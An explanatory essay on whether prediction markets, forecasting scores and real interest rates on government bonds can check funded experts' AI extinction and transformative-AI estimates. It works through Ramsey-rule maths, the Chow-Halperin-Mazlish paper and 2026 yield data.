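# Interest rates and prediction markets as checks on AI risk estimates

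## How could a market price check an AI risk estimate?

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause some great harm, up to human extinction, usually by a stated date. Related estimates concern the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes living standards or survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nothing like either event has happened before, so nobody can calculate these probabilities from past frequencies. People rely on judgement instead, and their estimates differ widely. When a 2022 survey asked machine learning researchers about human-level AI, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that economists on average expect transformative AI later and worry less about extinction.

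Philanthropies, companies and governments with an interest in the answer fund many of the people who publish AI risk estimates, which invites charges of bias. Some critics say that people who live on grants for averting catastrophe will overestimate the risk, while others say that people who sell AI will underestimate it.

Either charge could be true, but it would be hard to prove. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and measuring error requires knowing the right answer. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a thousand days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no such series of outcomes to count. If a catastrophe never happens, that wouldn't show that a 10% estimate was wrong, since it already implied that a catastrophe was unlikely.

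Other fields can check for bias without knowing the right answer, by comparing studies with different funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition science which found that studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. The equivalent for AI risk would be an incentive-neutral benchmark, meaning an estimate whose makers gain nothing from its being too high or too low.

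### Who pays, and which way it might push

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest in which many figures are best guesses, puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million in 2025, and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. A grantee who concluded that the risk was negligible would weaken the case for their next grant. Estimates can be skewed even if nobody lies, because people who think the risk is small mostly work on something else. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch for AI systems escaping control, recommends philanthropic funding for it but concedes that safety philanthropy is not ideologically neutral.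 Funders' assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk could shape what the body monitors and how it frames its findings. Grantees also have some incentive to understate the risk, since a frightening estimate may cost them a hearing from legislators.

AI companies have a reason to give low risk estimates, because a low estimate clears a product for release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a February 2026 report that catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research was very low. METR, an outside evaluator, objects in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument misses the chance of research speeding up substantially before full automation. Despite this incentive, Anthropic in August raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from very low to low, as The Next Web's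 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Companies can also gain from high estimates, because a dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one, which investors like, and because safety rules may burden small rivals more. Outsiders will struggle to correct a bias in either direction because the technology industry controls the data that independent scientists would need, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out.

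Governments also have incentives both to play down AI risk and to emphasise it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan presents the race to develop frontier AI as an existential contest with China, according to a news article excerpted in *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*, a page from the AI Now Institute, a policy organisation. Officials who believe they are in a race have little incentive to accept reasons to slow down. The UK's AI Security Institute runs one of several grant programmes for alignment research listed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and it has some interest in AI being seen as a threat because that threat is the reason it exists.

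Funding for AI risk research is mixed, unlike in the nutrition review, where each researcher had one kind of funder. The safety lab FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists among its backers Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund supported by the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum. The research group Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes money from Google and a British government department, according to its *Support Us* page. Sorting risk estimates by whether the funding favors alarm or reassurance would therefore be guesswork, which is much of the reason people look for checks outside the field.

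### Betting on it

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the general idea in *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990). He argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story when they should reward them for being right. He thought this did the most harm on questions that matter to public policy, where each camp dismisses the other as self-interested and the honest consensus of experts is obscured. His remedy was to let people bet on the answers. For example, Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries called continental drift impossible, could have offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right, with a panel of geologists to judge in a century. To dispute that figure, his opponents would have had to bet against him rather than just ridicule him.

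Economists later tried this on a smaller scale. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes a market that a group at the Stockholm School of Economics set up for betting on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Those bets were much more practical than Wegener's because other scientists were already rerunning the experiments and would soon have the answers.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a stated date. *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives the standard example of a contract that pays $1 if a particular candidate wins an election. Suppose a similar contract pays $1 if an AI system passes a named test by the end of next year, and it trades at 20 cents. That price is usually read as the traders' collective estimate that the chance is about 20%. Someone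 who thinks the chance is 35% expects to make 15 cents on each contract they buy, and someone who thinks it is 5% expects to make 15 cents on each contract they sell. Their trades move the price.

Market prices appeal to people worried about bias because traders lose money on average whether they overestimate or underestimate a risk. If a contract trades at 20 cents, a trader who buys it out of a taste for alarming stories loses an average of 10 cents per contract when the real chance is 10%, and a complacent seller loses the same amount when it is 30%.

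Reading prices as forecasts in this way relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably profit by knowing better. If it were common knowledge that the 20-cent contract was really worth 35, people would buy it until it cost 35. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. In a January 2023 forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say that an asset's current price is almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows in which direction. They also report that after the announcement of the hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat, although the use of lithium was secret. That case differs from AI because somebody in 1954 knew what was in the bomb, while nobody today knows how transformative AI will turn out, so there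 is no secret for traders to discover.

The same post mentions an old difficulty with testing the hypothesis. To show that a price is wrong, you need a model of the right price, and if the two disagree, either one may be wrong. The problem is mild for a contract that pays $1 or nothing and much worse for a bond.

### Forecasting platforms are not markets

Metaculus, which news stories often mention alongside prediction markets, is a forecasting platform that pools probability estimates and scores them for accuracy. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market, since its users buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash, and Metaculus divides each tournament's prize pool according to performance.

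A well-designed scoring rule can still ensure that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. One common rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 50% to sound worried raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 5% to sound calm raises it to about 0.18.

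Panels of superforecasters, generalists whom organisers select for high accuracy on earlier questions, are not markets either, because they submit probabilities that outsiders cannot trade against. Forecasts can be as accurate as market prices without trading. Metaculus, for example, reports that it beat real-money prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. But these methods lack the mechanism behind market efficiency. Someone who is certain that the Metaculus crowd is wrong can only add one more forecast, whereas in a large market they could bet a fortune on their view. Chow and colleagues therefore decline to extend their argument about efficient prices to Metaculus, or to Manifold, where people have traded in play money.

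### Bonds

Nobody had to invent a market for the other candidate. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell on, and the simplest kind makes a single payment at the end. Say it pays $100 in ten years and costs $74.41 today. The buyer earns 3% a year, and that annual return is the bond's yield. In the notation of Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, slightly simplified, a bond that delivers 1 unit in h years at a price of P today has the yield

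y = P^(−1/h) − 1.

If people care less about having money ten years from now and the price drops to $67.56, the yield rises by one percentage point, or 100 basis points, to 4%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions.

That 4% is a nominal yield, which means it is measured in dollars. If consumer prices rise by 2.5% a year, the lender's purchasing power grows by only about 1.5% a year. This return after inflation is the real interest rate. Nobody can observe the real rate that lenders expect from an ordinary bond, because it depends on how much inflation they expect. Economists used to estimate expected inflation with statistical models, which Chow and colleagues consider a poor method.

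Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, largely remove the need to guess inflation when measuring real interest rates. They are US government bonds whose principal follows the consumer price index and whose fixed interest rate applies to the adjusted principal, according to TreasuryDirect. If consumer prices rise by 3%, the principal on $1,000 of TIPS at 2% becomes $1,030, and the half-yearly payment rises from $10 to $10.30. Because the bond already compensates for inflation, its yield is a real yield. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* page lists these yields for maturities of 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. They are the usual measure of real interest rates, though slightly distorted because traders also want compensation for risk and for bonds that are hard to sell quickly.

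Andrews and Farboodi assume that people who take transformative AI seriously will change how they save and invest, and that this should show up in the prices of long-term assets with no direct link to AI, such as government bonds. Chow and colleagues argue more specifically that expecting either explosive growth or extinction would push real interest rates up. If they are right, even pension funds and banks that have never taken a position on AI risk produce a sort of estimate of it every day.

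### What the benchmark has to get right

Economists have already run this kind of check on climate science, which critics also accuse of exaggeration. *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019) examined weather futures for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020. The summer contracts pay $20 for each "cooling degree day" in a month. Each degree by which a day's average temperature exceeds 65°F counts as one, so a day averaging 85°F counts as 20. The traders are mostly insurers and firms hedging against the weather, plus some speculators. Futures prices implied warming at the same annual rate as climate models forecast. If the modellers had been exaggerating the warming of those years, anyone could have made money by selling the summer contracts.

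For a market price or a pooled forecast to do the same job for AI risk, it has to meet three conditions.

A market price can check an AI risk estimate only if it responds to the risk in question. The climate result is limited in this respect. BloombergQuint warns that the prices were for weather 10 to 30 days away, and that a trader can expect a warm July without believing the worst forecasts for later in the century. Share prices are a worse check on AI risk. A chipmaker's shares may soar because investors expect AI to go well, but Chow and colleagues point out that a high share price does not indicate the risk of extinction.

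To check a risk estimate, a market price must also be well informed, which requires that people who know better can gain enough by trading. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* describes a small site called Futuur whose price implied only a 75% chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024. The author was about 100% sure they would not, but the market held only about $100 and a trader could make only about $33, so the price stayed wrong. US Treasuries, of which private investors held about $17 trillion when Chow and colleagues wrote their post, do not have this problem. But a large market does not help if the payoff is too far away. The FAQ gives the example of a contract on artificial general intelligence in 2050, where correcting a small error would tie up money for decades that could earn more in shares.

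Finally, the benchmark must itself be unbiased. Astral Codex Ten writes that an ideal prediction market "cannot be biased", but reports a persistent conservative bias on PredictIt, a site that capped bets at $850. Traders can also adopt a bias from the experts they rely on. Schlenker and Taylor found that weather contract prices tracked climate models more closely than local temperature records, which suggests that traders were taking their expectations from the scientists. That was harmless because the contracts settled every month, so a trader who copied a bad model would soon have lost money. Traders who take their view of AI catastrophe from funded researchers could share those researchers' bias for decades before losing money on any contract or bond.

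## Why would expecting transformative AI or extinction raise real interest rates?

People have little reason to save this year if they expect to be rich next year, or if they expect to die by then and have nobody to leave money to. Economists explain both cases by consumption smoothing, people's preference for steady spending over time. Chow and colleagues applied this to AI in a January 2023 forum post. If savers expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, they would lend less, and governments and companies would have to offer a higher real interest rate to borrow the same amount.

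Halperin said in a podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin's *Basil Halperin*, that he had kept looking for a large market where people could bet on when advanced AI would arrive, but never found one. The three economists therefore looked for an existing price that depended on when people expected it. They turned the post into an academic paper in November 2023 and have kept revising it. The latest version, from June 2026, is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

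In the November 2023 version, Chow and colleagues define "aligned" transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, and "unaligned" AI as AI that causes human extinction. Much of what people fear from AI, such as mass unemployment or a pandemic that kills millions, fits neither definition.

### A saver's choice

Imagine a saver who spends $50,000 this year and is wondering whether to lend one more dollar for a year. The real interest rate she will want, r, depends on these quantities:

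- ρ (rho) is her time preference, the extra return she wants simply for waiting a year.
- δ (delta) is the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year.
- g is the rate at which she expects her spending to grow.
- γ (gamma) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer. At γ = 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar, and at γ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter.

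In symbols, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who spends c a year. The dollar she lends would have been worth c₀^(−γ) to her now. Next year she gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth c₁^(−γ), but she marks them down for the wait, and she collects only if she is alive. Lending and spending are equally attractive to her when

c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × c₁^(−γ) × (1 − δ) / (1 + ρ).

Her spending next year, c₁, is (1 + g) times her spending this year, so

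1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ).

When the quantities are small, this is close to

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg.

If the market rate is below this, she would rather spend the dollar than lend it. When most savers feel the same way, borrowers have to offer higher rates until people will lend again. Economists call the equation the Ramsey rule, and usually include extinction risk in ρ. In place of γ, the 2023 post uses σ and the academic paper uses 1/σ.

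With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no extinction risk, a saver who expects 2% growth expects to spend $51,000 next year and wants an interest rate of about 3%. If she expects 30% growth, she expects to spend $65,000. An extra dollar next year is then worth only as much to her as 77 cents today, so she wants a rate of about 31%. Chow and colleagues use this example and note that real rates in their data never went above 5%.

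The size of the jump depends heavily on γ, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5. For the fast-growing economy, the exact formula gives a real rate of 15% with γ at 0.5 and 71% with γ at 2, either of which would be unmistakable. An annual extinction risk of 1% adds about one percentage point regardless of γ.

So far the saver knows how fast she will get richer. If she is unsure, she will save a bit more as a precaution, because an extra dollar is worth most to her in the years when things go badly. For growth that varies roughly along a bell curve with variance V, the equation becomes

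r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V.

The new term is normally tiny. If growth typically misses its forecast by two points, the term lowers the interest rate by only about 0.02 points at γ = 1. But AI could make it much larger. Suppose a saver with γ = 1 sees a 10% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects 2% growth. She would want an interest rate of over 14%. If she instead sees a 10% chance of a disaster that halves her spending but leaves her alive, she would value savings so much that she'd accept a rate of about −7%. Chow and colleagues accept that disasters with survivors probably lower real rates. Interest rates could therefore look normal even if investors feared both kinds of catastrophe.

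In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing rates up, and mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion. This borrowing raises rates, as consumption smoothing does, but it also makes high rates a less clear sign that people expect transformative AI, because companies may borrow heavily for a technology that is profitable but not transformative.

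### When the future is only a possibility

Almost everyone who worries about AI gives a probability that 30% growth or extinction will come by some date. This affects interest rates much less than certainty that either will come next year would.

Take a bond that pays $1 in T years. Suppose investors come to believe there is a chance q that money will be worthless by then, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is so rich that an extra dollar buys nothing they want. If their other expectations stay the same, they will pay only 1 − q times as much for the bond as before. A bond with a continuously compounded yield of y costs e^(−yT), so the lower price means that the yield has risen by

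−ln(1 − q) / T.

This follows from the bond-pricing model in the appendix of Andrews and Farboodi. In percentage points, it gives:

| Chance that money is worthless before the bond repays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.03 | 7.68 |

"Worthless" is an approximation for the good outcome. Ten years of 30% growth would make people about 14 times richer, so at γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth a fourteenth of what it is worth today. That is close enough to zero for the table to be roughly right.

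Even a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years (the second row) adds only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year yield, and other forces move rates by much more. During 2022 alone, the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March to 1.6% at the end of December. Changes over longer periods are larger still. *A Capital Market Equilibrium Perspective on the Natural Rate of Interest* (Rachel, 2025) looks at the natural rate, which balances the supply of capital with the demand for it. It attributes a fall of about five percentage points in advanced economies since 1970 to changes in both supply and demand, especially supply. To detect a 10% extinction risk in a bond yield, an economist would need to know what the yield would have been without AI to within a few tenths of a point, and nobody knows it that precisely.

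The test can therefore count only against confident predictions of imminent change. One candidate is the forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who in 2022 put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. If she was right, a 30-year bond bought that year had at least an even chance of repaying in a world where money hardly mattered, and investors who agreed with her would have wanted at least 2.3 percentage points of extra yield. Chow and colleagues put Cotra's probabilities into a standard growth model and got real rates well above the actual ones. They argued that markets were firmly rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

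Interest rates can't be used to check the 10% median estimate from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, or a company's assurance that the risk is negligible, because a bond yield consistent with a 10% risk is about equally consistent with zero. Halperin acknowledges a similar limit for growth. In March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he told the Mercatus Center podcast that the method was a "simple gut check" for growth of 10% or 30%, and that even 5% growth, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

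The date of the danger matters as well as its probability, because a bond that repays before then is unaffected. The podcast's host asked Halperin whether the eventual heat death of the universe should make interest rates very high today, and Halperin replied that it should do so only for a bond that lasts that long.

A bond yield also can't distinguish extinction from abundance. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, people's lives after money stops mattering don't affect what they will pay for a bond today, so extinction and limitless abundance have the same effect on yields. If a yield allows for a 20% chance that money becomes worthless, that could be a 20% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of abundance, or some of each. A low real rate is therefore evidence against predictions of either outcome, but a high one would not show which outcome investors expected.

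### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

The textbook link between growth and real interest rates has been surprisingly hard to find in data. Chow and colleagues first compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with each country's economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The researchers concede that the periods overlap, the four economies tend to move together, and other influences on rates, such as ageing populations, were changing at the same time. If one takes the fitted line "far too seriously", as they put it, the US 10-year real rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade.

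For the academic paper, Chow and colleagues used a better source, the Consensus Economics surveys, which ask professional forecasters in 89 countries about growth and inflation over the next ten years. They compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real rates, taken from inflation-linked bonds where possible. Elsewhere they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insuring against it, because default risk raises yields for reasons unrelated to growth.

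In the sample with inflation-linked bonds, one extra point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, which has many more emerging economies, the figure was only 0.19. The paper gives more weight to changes over time, because errors in measuring a country's default risk matter less there. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. This average is an estimate of γ in the rate equation. If it held for AI, a move from 2% to 30% expected growth would add about 15 points to real rates, which is half the textbook figure but still very large.

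That is a big assumption. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in real-rate changes. To limit noise, the analysis also excluded every case in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, though the paper reports that the results mostly hold with those cases included. Applying the estimate to a 28-point jump therefore means extrapolating to a change more than fifty times larger than any it was based on.

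It is also unclear whether the link is causal. The authors planned to test this with patent announcements, which change growth expectations for reasons that have little to do with interest rates, but they had not yet written that part of the paper in November 2023. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, summarising the June 2026 version, more cautiously describe a positive correlation.

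They also list five earlier studies that found a modest or even negative relationship, and suggest that the results differ because those studies used short-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both. This explanation has some merit. Over a year or two the relationship can be negative, because a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy. Crude inflation estimates can also be quite inaccurate. In September 2023, a model that simply projected past US inflation forward would have forecast 3.7% for the next year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

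The longest data set is harder to dismiss, because it uses long-term rates. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, in *Longrun Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates*, traced real rates in advanced economies over seven centuries and found a persistent decline since the Renaissance. In an investment newsletter, Klement reports that in long-run data of this kind higher growth has, if anything, gone with lower real rates, and that statistical analysis finds no lasting link between them. This is a problem for the theory because transformative AI is usually compared to the industrial revolution, and real rates kept falling during it. Chow and colleagues reply that lenders in earlier centuries faced a serious risk of default, which has since receded, and point to a spike in the estimated rates during the Napoleonic wars. It may also matter that the industrial revolution raised growth by only a couple of percentage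 points over many decades, and that few lenders in 1780 can have expected it. Falling default risk could easily hide an effect that small, but it could not hide the effect of a jump to 30% growth that investors expected.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

Nobody has a record of how extinction risk has varied over time to compare with interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found "essentially zero" evidence on how the two are related. They rely instead on studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed.

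When a new AIDS therapy reached some areas of Malawi before others, people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment in Malawi, researchers gave accurate survival figures to people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Another study looked at people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also cite a US survey in which people who were more pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after the researchers adjusted for income and attitudes to risk. They also cite a study of Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell sharply, which found that each additional year of life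 expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They don't show that interest rates respond, and much of what they measure is schooling and livestock, which have little direct connection to the bond market. The people studied also had good reason to believe what they learned about their own survival, whereas an investor who hears that AI might kill everyone has only an argument and a disputed probability to go on. However, the studies may understate the effect of expecting extinction, because a dying parent can still save for the children, and extinction would remove that motive too.

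The nearest thing to evidence about how a shared catastrophe affects saving comes from the Cold War, and Chow and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In their 2023 post, they cite a few papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In their academic paper, they say a 1990 survey of 431 Americans showed the opposite, and report one comparison of 19 rich countries in which greater fear of nuclear war went with lower saving. They put little weight on any of this evidence. Most people would expect a nuclear war to leave survivors, and savings might be very useful to them.

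### Why bonds and not shares

Chow and colleagues object to using AI companies' share prices, seemingly the obvious measure, to find out what investors think about AI. Their basic objection is that a share price can't separate extinction risk from hopes of profit, but they also have some less obvious ones.

A company might build transformative AI and not get to keep the profits. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a firm that had the technology. The company might also be privately held, so no stock index would directly reflect its prospects.

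Even a share that pays out a fixed slice of the whole economy could fall in price on news of faster growth. Its owner will receive larger dividends, but if the argument about interest rates is right, investors will also discount those dividends at a higher rate. Suppose dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, g, and investors want a return of r. The share then costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%, investors want 5%, and the share costs 33 times its dividend. If expected growth rises to 3%, they want 7%, and the price drops by a quarter, to 25 times the dividend.

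Higher expected growth lowers share prices if γ is above 1 and raises them if it is below 1. (One sentence in the November 2023 paper reverses this rule, though the example beside it is right.) Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1. Those who study share prices mostly assume it is below, while macroeconomists often assume it is above, and one estimate from the behaviour of mortgage borrowers puts it at 10. Until that dispute is settled, nobody can tell whether a rising stock market means that investors expect more growth or less. For real interest rates, the value of γ changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

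Land and raw materials have some appeal as alternatives, because AI might replace workers without being able to make more copper or more land in Manhattan. But their prices also depend on interest rates, and they too would be worthless after human extinction.

### More of the same, or something new

The rate equation treats growth as more of the same good, and people value each additional unit of a good less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that some growth consists of new goods, which can give people new reasons to want money.

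Someone in 1900 who expected to be ten times richer would have had little reason to save if the money could buy only more candles and horses. Saving might have looked much more sensible if they had known about antibiotics and air travel. Likewise, people who expect AI to bring expensive treatments that add decades to their lives may want to have as much money as possible when the treatments go on sale. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people get. In that case, the prospect of aligned AI would not change real rates.

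The paper identifies another exception in people who care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. If AI makes the whole world thirty times richer, such people are no better off and have no reason to save less. The paper argues that this would probably weaken the effect of growth but not remove it, because few people care only about relative spending. It treats ordinary households' failure to think about AI as a smaller problem, since professional investors who do think ahead could still move the rate.

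Neither exception changes the effect of extinction risk. Someone who dies can't use savings to buy new goods or to keep up with other people, and a higher chance of death raises real rates in every class of model the paper reviews. The more seriously one takes the objection about new goods, the more reason there is to attribute a high real rate to fear of extinction rather than hopes of abundance.

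### A race for wealth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish may also underestimate how far rates would rise. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) starts from their growth scenario, leaves out extinction, and adds competition for ownership of the AI. In this model, transformative AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives. Their former wages go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households get control of more of it.

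The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share, and the model reduces to the growth scenario of Chow and colleagues. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more, and at λ = 4 it gets 46% more. When λ is above zero, each household therefore tries to save more than the others before transformative AI arrives. Because they all do this, their shares stay the same despite years of reduced spending.

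Interest rates rise even though everyone is desperate to save, because only capital, such as a stake in a company, counts towards a household's share of the AI. Bonds don't count, so anyone who lends money gives up a larger share and wants compensation for it on top of the normal return. Meanwhile, all the extra saving goes into factories and machines, whose ordinary profits fall as they become more plentiful. A gap therefore opens between interest rates and the return on capital, which usually stay close together.

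Maresca sets γ at 1 and growth after AI arrives at 30% a year, and takes the arrival dates from Cotra's forecasts and from Metaculus. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% with λ at 1, but are about 3% with no race. With Maresca's settings, the rate equation gives 2.8% for an economy with no prospect of AI. So without the race, a population that fully believed those forecasts would barely move the one-year rate, because the chance of transformative AI arriving in any single year is small.

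If the race is real, normal interest rates are much stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But the result depends on every household believing the same forecasts, and Maresca doubts that most households think about AI this way. It also depends on how the gains are shared. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a later model of his in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

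## What do today's real interest rates imply about AI?

Real interest rates have risen a lot since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote about them. The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By mid-August 2026 it was around 3%, near an 18-year high, according to Robertson's Reuters article *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.36% on 13 July 2026, up from 2.06% a year earlier, according to Treasury data republished in YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). EconoTimes reported that it reached 2.92% on 16 November (*U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026) and was 2.91% on 2 December (*U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

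Real rates have risen, as we would expect if the prospect of transformative AI or extinction raises them. But much of the rise came too early to have much to do with AI. Monthly averages in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.71% in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so more than three-fifths of the climb from the low to 3% happened before most investors had given AI much thought.

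Yields have risen abroad too. In August, British and German 10-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. Capital Economics, a consultancy, observed that government bond yields had risen most where public finances were riskiest, in the US, the UK, France and Italy. AI alone does not easily explain this difference between countries, since human extinction would affect holders of every country's bonds equally.

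### Turning yields into a probability

A chance q that money becomes worthless within T years adds −ln(1 − q)/T to the yield on a T-year bond. Turned around, the formula gives the chance that would account for a given rise in yields:

q = 1 − e^(−T × rise).

The 30-year yield has risen 1.4 percentage points, from 1.6% to 3%. Over 30 years, that comes to 0.014 × 30 = 0.42, and 1 − e^(−0.42) is about 0.34. If AI were the only thing that had moved the yield, investors who saw no chance of extinction or limitless abundance in 2022 would now see about a 34% chance of one or the other by 2056.

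Nobody should quote this as the market's estimate. It assumes that the yield would still be 1.6% if nobody expected anything dramatic from AI, and the only thing special about 1.6% is that Chow and colleagues happened to be writing at the time. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Assumed yield without AI | 30-year real yield | Rise to 3% (points) | Implied chance within 30 years |
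|---|---|---|---|
| Low of November 2021 | −0.44% | 3.44 | 64% |
| Average for 2019 | 0.78% | 2.22 | 49% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 34% |
| February 2010 | 2.16% | 0.84 | 22% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | 0.52 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | 0.27 | 8% |

The probability of AI doom or abundance that we can infer from today's real interest rates depends on what rate we consider normal. It could be 50% if 2019 rates were normal, but zero if 3% is a normal return on lending to a government with America's debts.

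Economists can't say which baseline is right. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) compare four models that use bond prices to estimate the natural rate. They measure this as the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models' estimates differ by about a percentage point. Over 30 years, a one-point error in the baseline could make investors appear to see a 26% chance of catastrophe or abundance when they see none.

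The 10-year yield is more informative about the near future. Suppose lenders would accept a real return of zero without AI. A yield of 2.91% is then consistent with up to a 25% chance that money becomes worthless within ten years. For a 50% chance, the yield without AI would have to be about −4%. If the theory is right, bond yields are still inconsistent with the view that extinction or limitless abundance is more likely than not by 2036.

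Comparing bonds of different lengths also helps a little. Traders can use the prices of 10-year and 20-year bonds to work out the interest rate on a 10-year loan that starts ten years from now, called the 10y10y forward rate. If investors expected AI within ten years, the 10-year yield would rise but this forward rate would not, because anyone who was still alive and still needed money by then would lend on the usual terms. Capital Economics reports that in most of the countries with the largest rate increases, the rise came mainly in long-dated bonds. That isn't the pattern we would see if investors expected AI soon. They may instead expect it in the 2040s, or worry about how governments will repay their debts.

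### Deficits or data centres

Economists debating the rise in yields in 2026 focused mostly on who was borrowing. Many of the investors and analysts in Robertson's article blamed AI companies for borrowing heavily while governments were doing the same. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute described a competition for capital with few recent precedents. Matt King of Satori Insights expected real yields to keep rising until they choked off the borrowing that was driving them up.

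Governments still borrow far more than the technology companies. Robertson puts the US deficit for the year at $1.9 trillion, or about 6% of GDP, with France at 5% and Britain at 4%. If the companies kept up their pace, they would borrow about $350 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of the US deficit. One European fund manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI.

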